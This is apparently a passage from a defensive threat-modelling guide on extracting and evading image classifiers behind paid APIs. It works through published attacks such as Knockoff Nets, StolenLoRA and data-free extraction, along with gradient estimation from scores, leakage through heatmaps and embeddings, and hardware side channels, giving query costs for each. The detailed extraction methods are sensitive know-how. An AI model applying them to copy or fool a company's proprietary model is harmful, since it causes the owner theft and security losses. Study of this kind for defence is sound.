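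*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng et al., 2025) shows how an adversary can turn class names into images for querying the target. A language model writes several descriptions of each class, specifying the subject, background, angle, lighting and style, and a public image generator turns each description into an image. The adversary sends the images to the target and trains a copy on its responses. A version that uses fewer queries first trains a rough copy with the class names as labels, then sends the target only the images for which the rough copy's prediction is uncertain or differs from the class name.

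With 10,000 queries, the best copy of a bird classifier reached 75.35% accuracy, compared with 88.09% for the target. On 102 kinds of flower, the copy reached 93.74% and the target 98.66%. An older attack that took its queries from three million captioned web photographs reached 70.95% on birds and 76.24% on flowers. A data-free attack, which generated its own images, stayed below 3% on both. All of these copies also had the advantage of starting from the same public model as the target.

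This complicates one of Shafran and colleagues' conclusions. They held that an adversary can't get by with both few relevant images and few queries, except where the target's answers to unrelated images are informative. The adversary in *StolenLoRA* owns no photographs of birds and makes only 10,000 queries. The two results are compatible if generated birds count as relevant images, which is sensible. But then relevant images are very easy to get for any class that a public generator draws well, such as birds or flowers. This probably doesn't extend to hairline cracks in one manufacturer's turbine blades, although Wang, Teng and colleagues didn't test anything so specialised.

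Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, do without the class names as well. Their program searches the internal space of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, for pictures on which the target is unsure, and sends a cluster of slight variations on each. Against a classifier of house numbers, 2,000 queries produced a copy with 52.1% agreement. That is a poor copy, though a good deal better than older data-free methods managed on the same budget. (The search works from the target's scores, while the experiments are supposed to return only labels, so the figure deserves some caution.)

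In their threat model, the adversary has no relevant images. The adversary stores none, but uses an image generator trained on an enormous collection of photographs, and so benefits from those photographs. A threat model with this assumption needs to specify whether access to a generator counts as having images.

### Public pretrained models

Companies often start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large general collection of images, and adapt it to their own classes. They may retrain the whole network or only its last layer. Adversaries can download the same pretrained models.

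*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) studied the consequences of this. Its largest target, a vision transformer named ViT-L/16, has 303 million weights. If the company adapts it to ten classes by training only the last layer, which has 1,024 inputs and ten outputs, about 10,250 of the weights are the company's own. Anyone can download the rest, so the assumption that the adversary doesn't know the weights is false for more than 99.99% of them.

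The adversary in the study made 5,000 queries with random ImageNet photographs, received only labels, and built its copy by training the last layer of a public ViT-L/16. Raj and Varma compared targets built on large vision transformers with targets built on ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks. The table shows the two ends of the range for targets with a newly trained last layer. Indoor-67 contains images of room interiors, and Caltech-256 contains images of everyday objects.

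| Dataset | ResNet-18 target: accuracy | ResNet-18 target: agreement with copy | ViT-L/16 target: accuracy | ViT-L/16 target: agreement with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.74% | 73.20% | 97.61% | 94.28% |
| Indoor-67 | 54.70% | 40.22% | 87.39% | 60.52% |
| Caltech-256 | 67.75% | 46.23% | 94.13% | 62.94% |

Raj and Varma conclude that building on a large pretrained model makes a classifier easier to steal, and that owners must choose between accuracy and privacy. The agreement figures support this less strongly than they seem to. The ResNet-18 target misclassifies almost a fifth of its CIFAR-10 images, and a good copy won't reproduce all those mistakes. The copy was more accurate than the target, at 82.97%, which would suit a thief who wants a working model. When the owner retrains every layer, the gap in agreement between ResNets and vision transformers nearly vanishes on CIFAR-10.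 A ResNet-34 target had 93.96% agreement with its copy, and a medium-sized vision transformer had 91.06%. On Indoor-67, the vision transformers remained easier to copy, by between 4 and 15 points.

The adversary seems to gain more from a strong pretrained model than from one that matches the target. Against the ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, a copy built on CLIP, a public model trained on captioned pictures, reached 77.12% agreement, while a copy built on ResNet-34 reached 64.53%. A copy that used the target's own architecture and pretrained weights reached 69.42% on CIFAR-10 and only 25.27% on Caltech-256, well below the ViT-L/16 copies in the table.

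*StolenLoRA* provides contrary evidence from targets that use LoRA, a method that freezes a pretrained network and trains a small set of additional weights. When the copy started from a different pretrained model, the best result fell from 75.35% to 50.14% for birds and from 93.74% to 61.16% for flowers. Both starting points had the same architecture, so the whole drop came from the pretrained weights. An adversary who knew "the architecture, but not the weights" could have ended up with either copy.

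(The abstract of *StolenLoRA* gives a success rate of up to 96.60%, even with a different pretrained model. In the detailed results that figure belongs to the same pretrained model, and the best with a different one is 76.09%. Both are the copy's accuracy as a share of the target's.)

Some of that loss may come from a weaker starting point rather than the mismatch. The substitute had learned from 1.2 million images without labels, and the target's model from about 14 million. Wang, Teng and colleagues didn't try a different model of equal strength, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. A company should assume the worse case, in which the adversary starts from the same model the company used.

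Keeping secret which public model the classifier was built on is unlikely to help for long. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows how to identify it from top labels alone. For each candidate model, the adversary takes ordinary images and pairs each with an artificial one computed to produce nearly the same hidden activations in that candidate, then sends both to the target. The two images tend to get the same label if the classifier was built on that candidate, and often get different labels if it wasn't. The adversary picks the candidate with the most matching pairs, or concludes that none was used if even that candidate's share of matches is too low. The adversary does the heavy computation on its own machine, needs few queries, and can reuse the pairs against other targets.

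Having the pretrained weights a classifier was built on also helps an attacker evade it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) covers 352 classifiers built on 21 families of pretrained models. For making images that fool a target, having the pretrained weights helped as much as knowing everything else about how the owner had trained it.

### Writing the knowledge clause

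For the invented service, the entry "the architecture, but not the weights" could become:

The adversary knows the architecture, the resizing and cropping steps, and the full list of classes. It has an unlimited supply of relevant unlabeled images, either collected or generated. It can download every public pretrained model and knows which one the classifier started from. It does not know the weights the company changed or added in training, and it does not have the company's labels.

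The supply of relevant images is the entry most likely to differ between companies. For dog breeds or road signs, "unlimited" is accurate, and the adversary then needs the API mainly for labels. A company that classifies tissue slides might have grounds to write "at most 500", because hospitals restrict access to slides. It would then be relying on those hospitals' controls just as it relies on the security of its own server. It would also need to recheck the number periodically, since a single public release of slides, or an image generator that can produce them, would make the number wrong.

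## What the adversary may not see: weights, hidden activations and gradients

In the example threat model, the adversary cannot read weights, hidden activations or gradients. Being able to read all three is called white-box access, while the API gives black-box access. Some of these exclusions are harder to enforce than others. A company can keep its weight file on the server, but anyone can estimate gradients from the API's ordinary answers, and some products return gradients or hidden activations under another name.

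### What each excluded item is worth

An adversary who has the architecture and weights has the classifier and does not need to extract it. The adversary can also compute every hidden activation and gradient for any image without querying the API.

Hidden activations let the adversary solve the network one layer at a time. The 784-128-1 network from earlier has 100,609 unknowns, and each of its 128 hidden units has 784 weights and one constant. If the adversary sees each unit's sum before ReLU, every query yields one linear equation per unit, so 785 sufficiently varied images solve all 128 units at once. The adversary can then compute the last layer's inputs, and the raw outputs for the same images are more than enough to find that layer's 129 unknowns. If the adversary sees the values only after ReLU, negative sums show up as zeros and give no equation, so the adversary needs more images.

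An adversary may be able to copy a network with much less than full access to its weights, hidden activations and gradients. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) used physical access to a microcontroller to measure its electromagnetic emissions and learn which ReLU units were on and which were off. This information lets the adversary split the network into linear pieces and solve them separately, even with label-only access. Their copy of a network with 1.7 million weights reached 93.2% agreement with the original.

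Gradients show which changes to the image move the output, which is what an evasion attack needs. They also reveal weights. For a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w itself, so a single gradient gives away the whole model, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out. They also show how to recover a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose gradient is a sum over the units that are on:

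gradient = Σ wᵢ · Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i, and wᵢ is the weight on its output. If the adversary moves the input along a straight line, the gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, then jumps by wᵢ · Aᵢ or its negative. A binary search finds the jump, and subtracting the gradients on either side gives that unit's weights up to a sign, which a few more queries determine. The number of queries grows in proportion to h log h for h hidden units, regardless of the number of pixels in the image.

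### Estimating a gradient from scores

The API doesn't return gradients, but it returns scores, and a gradient is only a list of rates at which a score changes. Let P(x) be the score for image x, let gⱼ be the gradient for its j-th value, and let eⱼ be an image that is 1 at that value and 0 everywhere else. For a small step s,

P(x + s · eⱼ) ≈ P(x) + s · gⱼ

and rearranging gives the finite-difference estimate:

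gⱼ ≈ [P(x + s · eⱼ) − P(x)] / s

The adversary queries the original image once, then once more for each value. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 150,529 queries. In the running example, these queries cost about $151 and take 4.2 hours at ten queries a second. They also exceed the monthly quota, so the adversary needs a second account or has to wait until the next month.

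A more accurate version takes a step in both directions and divides the difference by 2s, which removes most of the error caused by curvature but takes two queries per value. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gives the total for a 299-by-299 image as 536,406 queries.

Rounding scores to whole percentages makes this method nearly useless, because changing one of the 150,528 input values almost never shifts a score by a whole percentage point.

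With precise scores, however, excluding gradients doesn't prevent anything that gradients would have made possible. Milli and colleagues prove this for their own algorithm. When they replace each gradient with a finite-difference estimate, it still recovers the network, using about d times as many queries for an input of d values. The exclusion puts the price up by a factor of d, which is a lot, but it remains a price. (Data-free attacks pay it too, since many of them train their image generator on estimated gradients.)

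### Rough gradients from random directions

An adversary rarely needs the whole gradient. The estimate from random noise patterns described earlier takes only two queries per pattern. It is right on average, but with few patterns most of it is random error. For n patterns and d values, the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

√(n / (n + d))

| Estimate for one 224-by-224 image | Queries | Price | Time | Correlation with the true gradient |
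|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value, one direction | 150,529 | $151 | 4.2 hours | near 1 |
| Every value, both directions | 301,056 | $301 | 8.4 hours | near 1 |
| 1,000 random patterns | 2,000 | $2 | 3.3 minutes | about 0.08 |
| 25 random patterns | 50 | $0.05 | 5 seconds | about 0.01 |
| 25 random patterns, labels only | 2,500 | $2.50 | 4.2 minutes | lower still |

A gradient estimate whose correlation with the true gradient is only 0.01 is enough for evasion. The 2018 attack used 50 queries per estimate, so its median of 11,550 queries produced 231 very rough gradients. Estimating a single gradient value by value at the same image size would take more than 20 times as many queries. The adversary only needs a direction that raises the wanted score, and the errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps. Random patterns also change every pixel at once, so they move the score further than changing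 a single pixel would, and the effect is less likely to be lost to rounding.

Each gradient estimate takes more queries when the API returns only a label, because almost every small change to the image leaves the label unchanged. The 2018 attack approximated each score by querying 50 noisy copies of the image, so an estimate that took 50 queries with scores took 2,500 without them. This 50-fold increase accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold gap between the median query counts given earlier for the top score and for the label alone.

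Some adversaries don't use gradients. Suya and colleagues report that the best evasion attacks under a fixed limit on pixel changes use random search, which tries changes and keeps the ones that help.

### Heatmaps computed from gradients

Customers sometimes want to know why a classifier chose a label. Many explanation tools respond with a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most, and the simplest heatmap is the gradient of the winning score. If the API returns that gradient unprocessed, one query costing a tenth of a cent replaces $151 worth of queries. People would still call this black-box access because the weights stay hidden, but the threat model can no longer assume that the adversary doesn't see gradients. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, and object that the label "black-box"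 hides differences of this kind.

Milli and colleagues tested how much an API that returns gradients would help an adversary copy a model, by training copies to match the target's gradients as well as its scores. For a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold on CIFAR-10. When the adversary used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little.

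A heatmap doesn't save every adversary 150,529 queries. In this test, each CIFAR-10 gradient replaced about ten ordinary queries, although it contains 3,072 numbers. A heatmap helps an adversary train a large copy with fewer queries, but it helps far more with evasion, because it supplies the exact direction that the adversary would otherwise have to estimate.

MEGEX, a later attack by Miura and colleagues, combined gradient heatmaps with machine-generated images. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without heatmaps needed 20 million. At the example price, that cuts the bill from $20,000 to $2,500, though one account would still need 25 months to send the queries.

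Companies usually process the gradient before showing it, but this gives limited protection. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy versions of an image, and Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between its heatmaps and raw gradients. MEGEX became less effective with processed gradients on CIFAR-10, but not on two easier datasets. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map of the regions that mattered to the prediction, yet Yan and colleagues used such maps to beat data-free attacks that had only predictions. Adding small distortions to the maps changed the accuracy of their copied models by at most 0.65 points.

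Heatmaps can also cause a rate limiter to undercount queries. Some methods, such as LIME, compute one explanation by running the classifier on many altered versions of the image. A limiter that counts requests will record one query, although the reply summarises the results of many. The dependable control is to leave heatmaps out of the public API, or at least to offer them only to vetted customers.

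### Embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers that an image network computes just before its class scores. Companies sell embeddings because customers can use them to find similar pictures or train small classifiers. An embedding is a hidden activation, so an API that returns it gives the adversary information that this threat model rules out.

If the API returns a 512-number embedding together with the logits, the last layer has 513 unknowns per class. The adversary can solve for all the classes at once with 513 queries, which cost about 51 cents. To copy the rest of the model, the adversary must train a network that produces the same embeddings, and several studies have found this to be cheap.

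*StolenEncoder* (2022) used 5,000 queries, costing $16, to copy the embedding network (encoder) that Clarifai sold through its API. The researchers had spent $931.60 using the service as intended, to train and test classifiers on its embeddings. Across three real-world encoders, classifiers built on the stolen copies kept at least 93% of the accuracy of classifiers built on the originals.

In *Can't Steal?* (2022), stealing a small encoder cost $11.83, compared with $58.68 to train it. *SSLGuard* (2022) reports that stealing a larger encoder cost $72.49, compared with $5,713.92 to train it, which is a much wider gap. These figures cover only query fees and rented computing. A company that sells embeddings should not list hidden activations among the things the adversary cannot see.

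### Routes that avoid the answers

The remaining routes don't depend on what the API returns. Each needs its own control, and a query limit is seldom the right one.

| Route | What it mostly reveals | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Depth of the network | Fixed or padded response times |
| Hardware shared with other tenants | Architecture | Dedicated machines, separate caches |
| Power use and electromagnetic emissions | Architecture and some weights | Locked server rooms, shielding |
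| Insiders | The weight file | Few permissions, second approvals, access logs |
| Break-ins and stray backups | The weight file | Patching, encryption, keys kept elsewhere |

Any customer can measure response times. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) showed that total running time reveals a network's depth, because the layers run one after another. An adversary whose program shares a processor with the classifier can learn more from traces left in the processor's cache, a small fast memory. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe one such attack that narrowed the possible architectures of a standard network, VGG-16, from 5.4 trillion to 16.

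Neither leak matters much here, because the threat model already assumes the adversary knows the architecture. Shared hardware still poses some risk to the weights. Coqueret and colleagues cite an attack that disturbs the memory of machines such as those behind prediction services, recovers some of the weights' bits, and infers the rest by training. It has worked on networks as large as ResNet-34.

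The weight file is the simplest target. A ResNet-18 with 11 million weights takes up about 45 megabytes, so someone could carry a copy out of the building on any phone, and the copying may not trigger alarms for large transfers. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but the server has to decrypt them to use them, and some employees need access to run the service. The company relies on permissions, logs and a second person's approval to guard against theft by those employees.

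### Whether redesign can close the side channels

Shafran and colleagues exclude side channels from their study because they think careful system redesign can fix most of them, while extraction through the API should keep working as long as the model returns its predictions unaltered. They are right about the API, because defences that make predictions less useful to a thief also tend to make them less useful to customers, whereas moving a classifier to a dedicated machine does not change its predictions.

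Mohammadi and colleagues list nine kinds of countermeasure to leaks from the hardware and conclude that significant gaps remain. Each kind covers only some channels and reduces speed, uses more power, takes up chip area or costs money. Most companies also rent their processors and can't redesign them, so their practical options are to rent whole machines and to choose a provider that keeps strangers away from them.

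A locked cabinet may not keep strangers far enough from the hardware to protect the model's weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network by holding a probe close to a small Nvidia processor. In a separate exploratory test, they detected weight-related signals from a graphics card running a language model at a distance of 100 cm, through glass. Detecting these signals falls far short of stealing a model from across a room, but it suggests that physical security also depends on the building's walls.

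The best reason to leave physical side channels out of the threat model is that they are very hard to use against a deep network. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an adversary who could measure power leakage without noise. The adversary needed 5,000 recordings to get a working copy of an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet-18, with 21 layers to extract, 200,000 recordings and more than $5,000 of computing were not enough. Data varies less in the deeper layers, which makes candidate weights harder to tell apart, and rounding in the arithmetic hides some of the remaining differences.

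Realistic noise made the attack far less effective. On another image network, an attack using 12.24 million recordings recovered exactly 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's. Partial recovery is still of some use to an adversary, who needs fewer labelled images to train the remaining layers after recovering the early ones.

The query limit slows this attack because each recording has to capture the classifier working on an image the adversary knows, and for an outsider that is generally an image they sent. At 100,000 queries a month, a single account would need more than ten years to make 12.24 million recordings. The limit no longer protects the classifier if the company later builds it into a camera or a drone, because a buyer can then run and measure it as often as they like.

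## How many queries a working copy takes

An adversary who wants to stop paying for a classifier usually imitates it by training a new model on its predictions. Published attacks have used between a few thousand and 20 million queries, and adversaries who have suitable images to send need the fewest.

### Imitation step by step

The adversary first chooses images, which may be photographs from the web, generated pictures or both. Each image goes to the API once, and the adversary stores the answer. The adversary then trains a copy to give the same answers, by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss summed over all the images x and classes k:

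loss = −Σₓ Σₖ pₖ(x) · log qₖ(x)

Here pₖ(x) is the probability the target gave class k, and qₖ(x) is the probability the copy gives it. Suppose the target rates a photograph 70% husky, 20% malamute and 10% Samoyed, while the half-trained copy rates it 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss for that photograph is 0.89, and it reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the copy matches the target's probabilities. If the API returns only the label "husky", p is 1 for husky and 0 for every other class. The loss is then −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training pushes the copy towards 100% husky however unsure the target was.

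Only sending images to the API uses up queries. Liang and colleagues ran 200 training passes over the same stored answers, and a rate limit does not affect that training.

Finally, the adversary can keep back some of the target's answers to test how often the copy agrees with them. Unlike measuring accuracy, this doesn't require images with known correct labels. Raj and Varma gave their adversary 5,000 queries and set aside a tenth of them for tuning the copy. The measured agreement holds only for images like those the adversary sent, and the company's customers may send quite different ones.

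### Why each extra query adds less

Liang and colleagues copied Microsoft's service for recognising facial expressions and measured how agreement grew with the number of queries. The prices below use the running example's rate of $1 per 1,000 queries.

| Queries | Price | Agreement with Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $0.26 | 68.9% |
| 512 | $0.51 | 73.8% |
| 1,024 | $1.02 | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | $2.05 | 79.4% |
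| 4,096 | $4.10 | 81.4% |
| 8,192 | $8.19 | 83.3% |
| about 12,200 | $12.20 | 84.4% |

The first doubling, from 256 to 512 queries, added almost five points. The doubling from 4,096 to 8,192 added less than two, although it took 16 times as many extra queries.

A query improves the copy most when the target's answer differs from the copy's prediction. Once the two agree on 80% of images, four out of five randomly chosen images usually add little. The remaining disagreements also tend to involve odd or ambiguous images, so correcting one does little for the others. Agreement eventually levels off because of the copy's own limits, such as the range of images it was trained on. Liang and colleagues cite the InverseNet attack, whose copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 45% agreement with 1,000 queries, 70% with 5,000, 81% with 10,000 and 82% with 15,000.

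This is a problem for a company that relies on a query limit. To hold the Microsoft copy to 69% agreement, a limit would have had to stop the adversary at 256 queries, which many honest customers would use up in an afternoon. Halving the adversary's budget from 8,192 to 4,096 queries would have lowered the copy's agreement by less than two percentage points.

### Knockoff Nets and the $30 copy

Early extraction attacks worked on small models. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed that an adversary can also imitate a full-sized image classifier without knowing its architecture, its training images or even what its classes mean. The adversary sent 60,000 photographs to the target and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned.

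The table shows results for photographs from ImageNet. In the random version, the adversary drew them at random. In the adaptive version, a program drew more often from ImageNet categories that had produced useful answers, meaning ones that were confident, varied or different from the copy's.

| Target's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy, random images | Copy, adaptive choice |
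|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 kinds of room | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

The copies kept between 82% and 96% of the target's accuracy with randomly chosen images. The bird copy fell in this range even though the adversary had no pictures of most of the species, but ImageNet does contain many other birds. Adaptive choice improved the copies of three targets and worsened the copy of the fourth, which assigned high confidence to every image, so its outputs didn't help the program choose. Adaptive choice saved many queries only when the adversary's pool already contained the target's training images. The bird copy then needed 10,000 queries to match what random choice achieved with 60,000.

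Orekondy and colleagues also reduced what the API returned for the 256 kinds of object. A copy reached 99% of the accuracy of one trained on full probabilities when the API rounded them to two decimals, 96% when it returned the top five scores, and 76% to 84% when it returned only the label. So the scores helped when the queries were unrelated photographs, as they did in the house-number tests described earlier.

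Orekondy and colleagues attacked a commercial service that describes faces, without naming the vendor, and their copies reached 76% to 82% of its accuracy. Their paper is best known for putting the cost of the API queries at $30, which corresponds to 30,000 queries at $1 per 1,000. That figure is accurate for the queries, but it leaves out the face photographs, the computing and the researchers' time. It also leaves out the test sets, which they built by collecting the API's answers on roughly 5,000 images and checking them by hand. A customer who needed the service's full accuracy would not have accepted one of the copies as a replacement.

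The attack also had the advantage that all four laboratory targets and their copies started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examined the attack with an adversary who again had public pretrained networks. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the 2019 paper found that Knockoff Nets performed well provided that target and copy both used pretrained networks. Many companies build classifiers this way, so the condition is often met. Researchers still use the method as a standard test, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

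### Four commercial services in 2023

Researchers usually attack models they trained themselves, but Liang and colleagues attacked the paid services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++, a face-recognition provider. To copy the facial-expression classifiers, they used four research collections of face photographs. They sent 80% of a collection to a service, trained a copy from random weights on the answers, and measured the copy's agreement with the service on the remaining 20%.

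| Collection | Queries | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | about 12,000 | 84% | 64% | 67% |
| EXPW | about 27,000 | 84% | 71% | 68% |
| FER+ | about 3,000 | 80% | 63% | 64% |
| KDEF | about 3,000 | not tested | 78% | 74% |

All of these attacks fit within one month's quota in the running example, and the largest would cost $27. It is less clear whether they produced working copies. A copy that agrees with Microsoft on 84% of faces might be good enough for an undemanding product. One that agrees with Amazon on 64% gives a different answer for more than a third of faces, so it is hard to call it a replacement. Liang and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because Amazon sorts expressions into eight classes while the others use seven, and because the services probably differ in their training data and in how they process images and scores.

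A copy that agrees closely with the original on one collection may also agree much less on others. The people photographed for KDEF were told to exaggerate their expressions. A copy of Amazon's service, trained on KDEF pictures, agreed with the service on 78% of other KDEF faces but only 34% of the more natural faces in RAFDB. Copies trained on EXPW, the largest collection, had the highest agreement on the other collections.

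Liang and colleagues then varied the attack to see what else mattered.

**The copy's architecture** made little difference. Switching between small and large ResNets changed agreement by less than 0.6 points for Amazon and less than 0.2 for Face++. Only AlexNet, a 2012 design, did much worse than the rest. A vision transformer also did worse than the ResNets, probably because 12,000 images were too few to train it well. Pretraining helped only slightly.

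The training procedure mattered more. Replacing a modern optimiser with plain gradient descent lowered the copy's agreement with Amazon's model from 64% to 56%. The adversary can avoid this loss by using the modern optimiser, which requires no extra queries.

An adversary can use unlabelled images to replace some queries. The API labels some photographs, the copy predicts labels for others, and the adversary trains the copy on a blend of both. With 256 queries to Amazon's API, this raised the copy's agreement with the API on FER+ from 41% to 50%. The gain against Microsoft's API was about one point.

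Choosing queries selectively instead of at random helped little and sometimes hurt. Liang and colleagues tested a method that uses the half-trained copy to pick photographs representing different parts of the collection. Against Microsoft on RAFDB, it never gained a full point over random choice, and on EXPW it did worse at every budget. They suspect that an early copy is too poor a model of faces to guide the choice, and that by the time it improves, the adversary has used most of the queries.

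Photographs that the adversary altered to fall near the copy's decision boundary gave inconsistent results. On FER+, they raised the copy's agreement with Amazon by several percentage points, but with 2,048 queries to Face++, they lowered agreement from 68% to 48%.

Rounding the scores was too weak a defence. Google's service described each expression with one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Liang and colleagues imitated this on Amazon and Face++ by replacing each score with the midpoint of its interval, so that anything between 0.5 and 0.7 became 0.6. The copy's agreement with Amazon fell by 1.7 points on average. With Face++, agreement fell slightly on two collections and rose slightly on the other two.

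They also found no sign that providers had strengthened their defences in 1.76 million queries recorded from 2020 to 2022. The largest change was a rise of almost six points in agreement with Microsoft's model on FER+, which they attribute to an update of that model, so a provider can make its classifier easier to copy by improving it.

Microsoft has since withdrawn its expression service, so nobody can repeat the most successful of these attacks. No later study appears to have measured query counts against commercial image classifiers. The figures for Amazon, Face++ and Google are at least three years old and come from a single task with seven or eight classes.

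### Newer classifiers in the laboratory

Laboratory tests on newer models suggest that a few thousand queries are still enough for an easy task. In Raj and Varma's tests on ViT-L/16 classifiers, described earlier, a copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier made with 5,000 label-only queries was 94.5% accurate, about three percentage points below the target.

Harder tasks needed more queries. With the same number, the copy reached 59.0% on room interiors and 62.8% on everyday objects, about 30 points below the target on both. Part of the reason may be that 5,000 queries allow 500 for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but only about 20 for each of 256 kinds of object. Raj and Varma also tried budgets from 2,000 to 20,000 queries on the room interiors, and found that extra queries helped more against vision transformers than against ResNets.

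The 2025 and 2026 query counts in earlier sections, 10,000 for the bird classifier and 25,000 for CIFAR-100, are similar. More queries can't make up for badly chosen images, and full scores didn't make up for them in the tissue-slide test in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*.

### Attacks that make their own images

An adversary with no images can have a program make them. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, did this by training two networks against each other. One is the copy. The other is a generator, which turns random numbers into images. The attack repeats five steps:

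1. The generator makes a batch of images.
2. The adversary sends the images to the target and also runs the copy on them.
3. The adversary measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
4. The adversary adjusts the copy to bring its answers closer to the target's.
5. The adversary adjusts the generator to make images on which the answers are further apart.

The measure of disagreement for one image is

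disagreement = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

where vᵢ is the target's logit for class i, worked out from the probabilities as described earlier, and sᵢ is the copy's. The copy tries to make this number small and the generator tries to make it large, so the generator keeps finding images on which the copy still has something to learn. The images needn't look like anything. They only have to expose a difference.

Adjusting the generator takes many queries because the adjustment depends partly on the target's gradient. Truong and colleagues estimate that gradient by making random nudges to each image, and each nudge requires another query.

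Copying a house-number classifier to 99% of its accuracy took 2 million queries. That task is unusually easy, since even a copy trained on purely random inputs was more than 84% accurate. Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier to 92% of its accuracy took 20 million queries.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) describes a version of the attack that needs only labels and uses fewer queries. Instead of estimating the target's gradient, the adversary uses the copy's gradient, which it can compute without querying the target and which becomes a better substitute as the copy improves. The generator starts from computer-drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses, and training rewards it for producing images that the copy assigns evenly across the classes. Without that reward, some classes hardly appeared, and the copy's accuracy was about six points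 lower.

The table compares these attacks on CIFAR-10, assuming the example price and one account limited to 100,000 queries a month. The last row covers the adversary from earlier who held half of the target's training images.

| Attack | Answers used | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Price | Time on one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | $20,000 | 17 years |
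| Older label-only attack, cited by Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | 4 billion | 93.7% | 50.2% | $4 million | 3,300 years |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | 8 million | 95.6% | 84.5% | $8,000 | 7 years |
| Half the training images | Probabilities | 25,000 | 95.5% | 92.1% | $25 | Under a month |

An attacker with no images therefore needed several hundred times as many queries and still got a worse copy. Targets with more classes were harder still to copy. On CIFAR-100, Sanyal and colleagues used computer-drawn shapes and 10 million queries to make a copy with 43.6% accuracy, compared with the target's 78.5%. When they trained the generator on CIFAR-10 photographs, whose classes are different, the copy reached 72.8%.

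Later work has reduced the number of queries needed. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses several generators and a filter that sends the target only the more difficult images, with the classes better balanced. It matched the final accuracy of earlier attacks with up to 75.7% fewer queries, and the adversary doesn't need to know the number of classes.

In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) train several copies at once, and the generator searches for images on which the copies disagree. If two copies give different answers, at least one must differ from the target, so the image is worth sending. The adversary can search for such images without querying the target.

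Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the copy's accuracy on real photographs swings up and down as the generator's images change, which final accuracy figures don't show. In one run of an earlier method, the copy was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. A researcher with a test set can keep the most accurate version, but an adversary with no real images can't tell which version that is or when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues' method reduces the swings by training the generator to keep some features of its images constant from one round to the next, and its accuracy is up to 10.3 points higher than the earlier method's.

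These attacks would probably work less well on a commercial service. Liang and colleagues object that real services reject images that look like noise, which is what an untrained generator produces. Most of the tests also use pictures 32 pixels wide. On birds and flowers, the data-free attack described earlier stayed below 3% accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring for a company whose images are hard to obtain, but an adversary who can use a public image generator has little reason to attempt a data-free attack.

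### What learning theory proves

Active learning is the study of how to choose which examples to have labelled, since labels from people are expensive. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that an extraction adversary has the same problem, except that the API provides the labels.

The adversary knows that the target belongs to some class of models, such as all linear classifiers that take d numbers as input, and outputs a copy after at most q queries. The attack succeeds if, for every possible target in the class, the copy's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The query complexity, written q(ε, δ), is the number of queries needed for the attack to succeed.

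The main observation in "Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction" is that any active-learning method that can make up its own examples is also an extraction attack, with the same query complexity. The adversary runs the learning method and sends each of its queries to the API. Because the API answers truthfully, the method's guarantee also holds for the attack.

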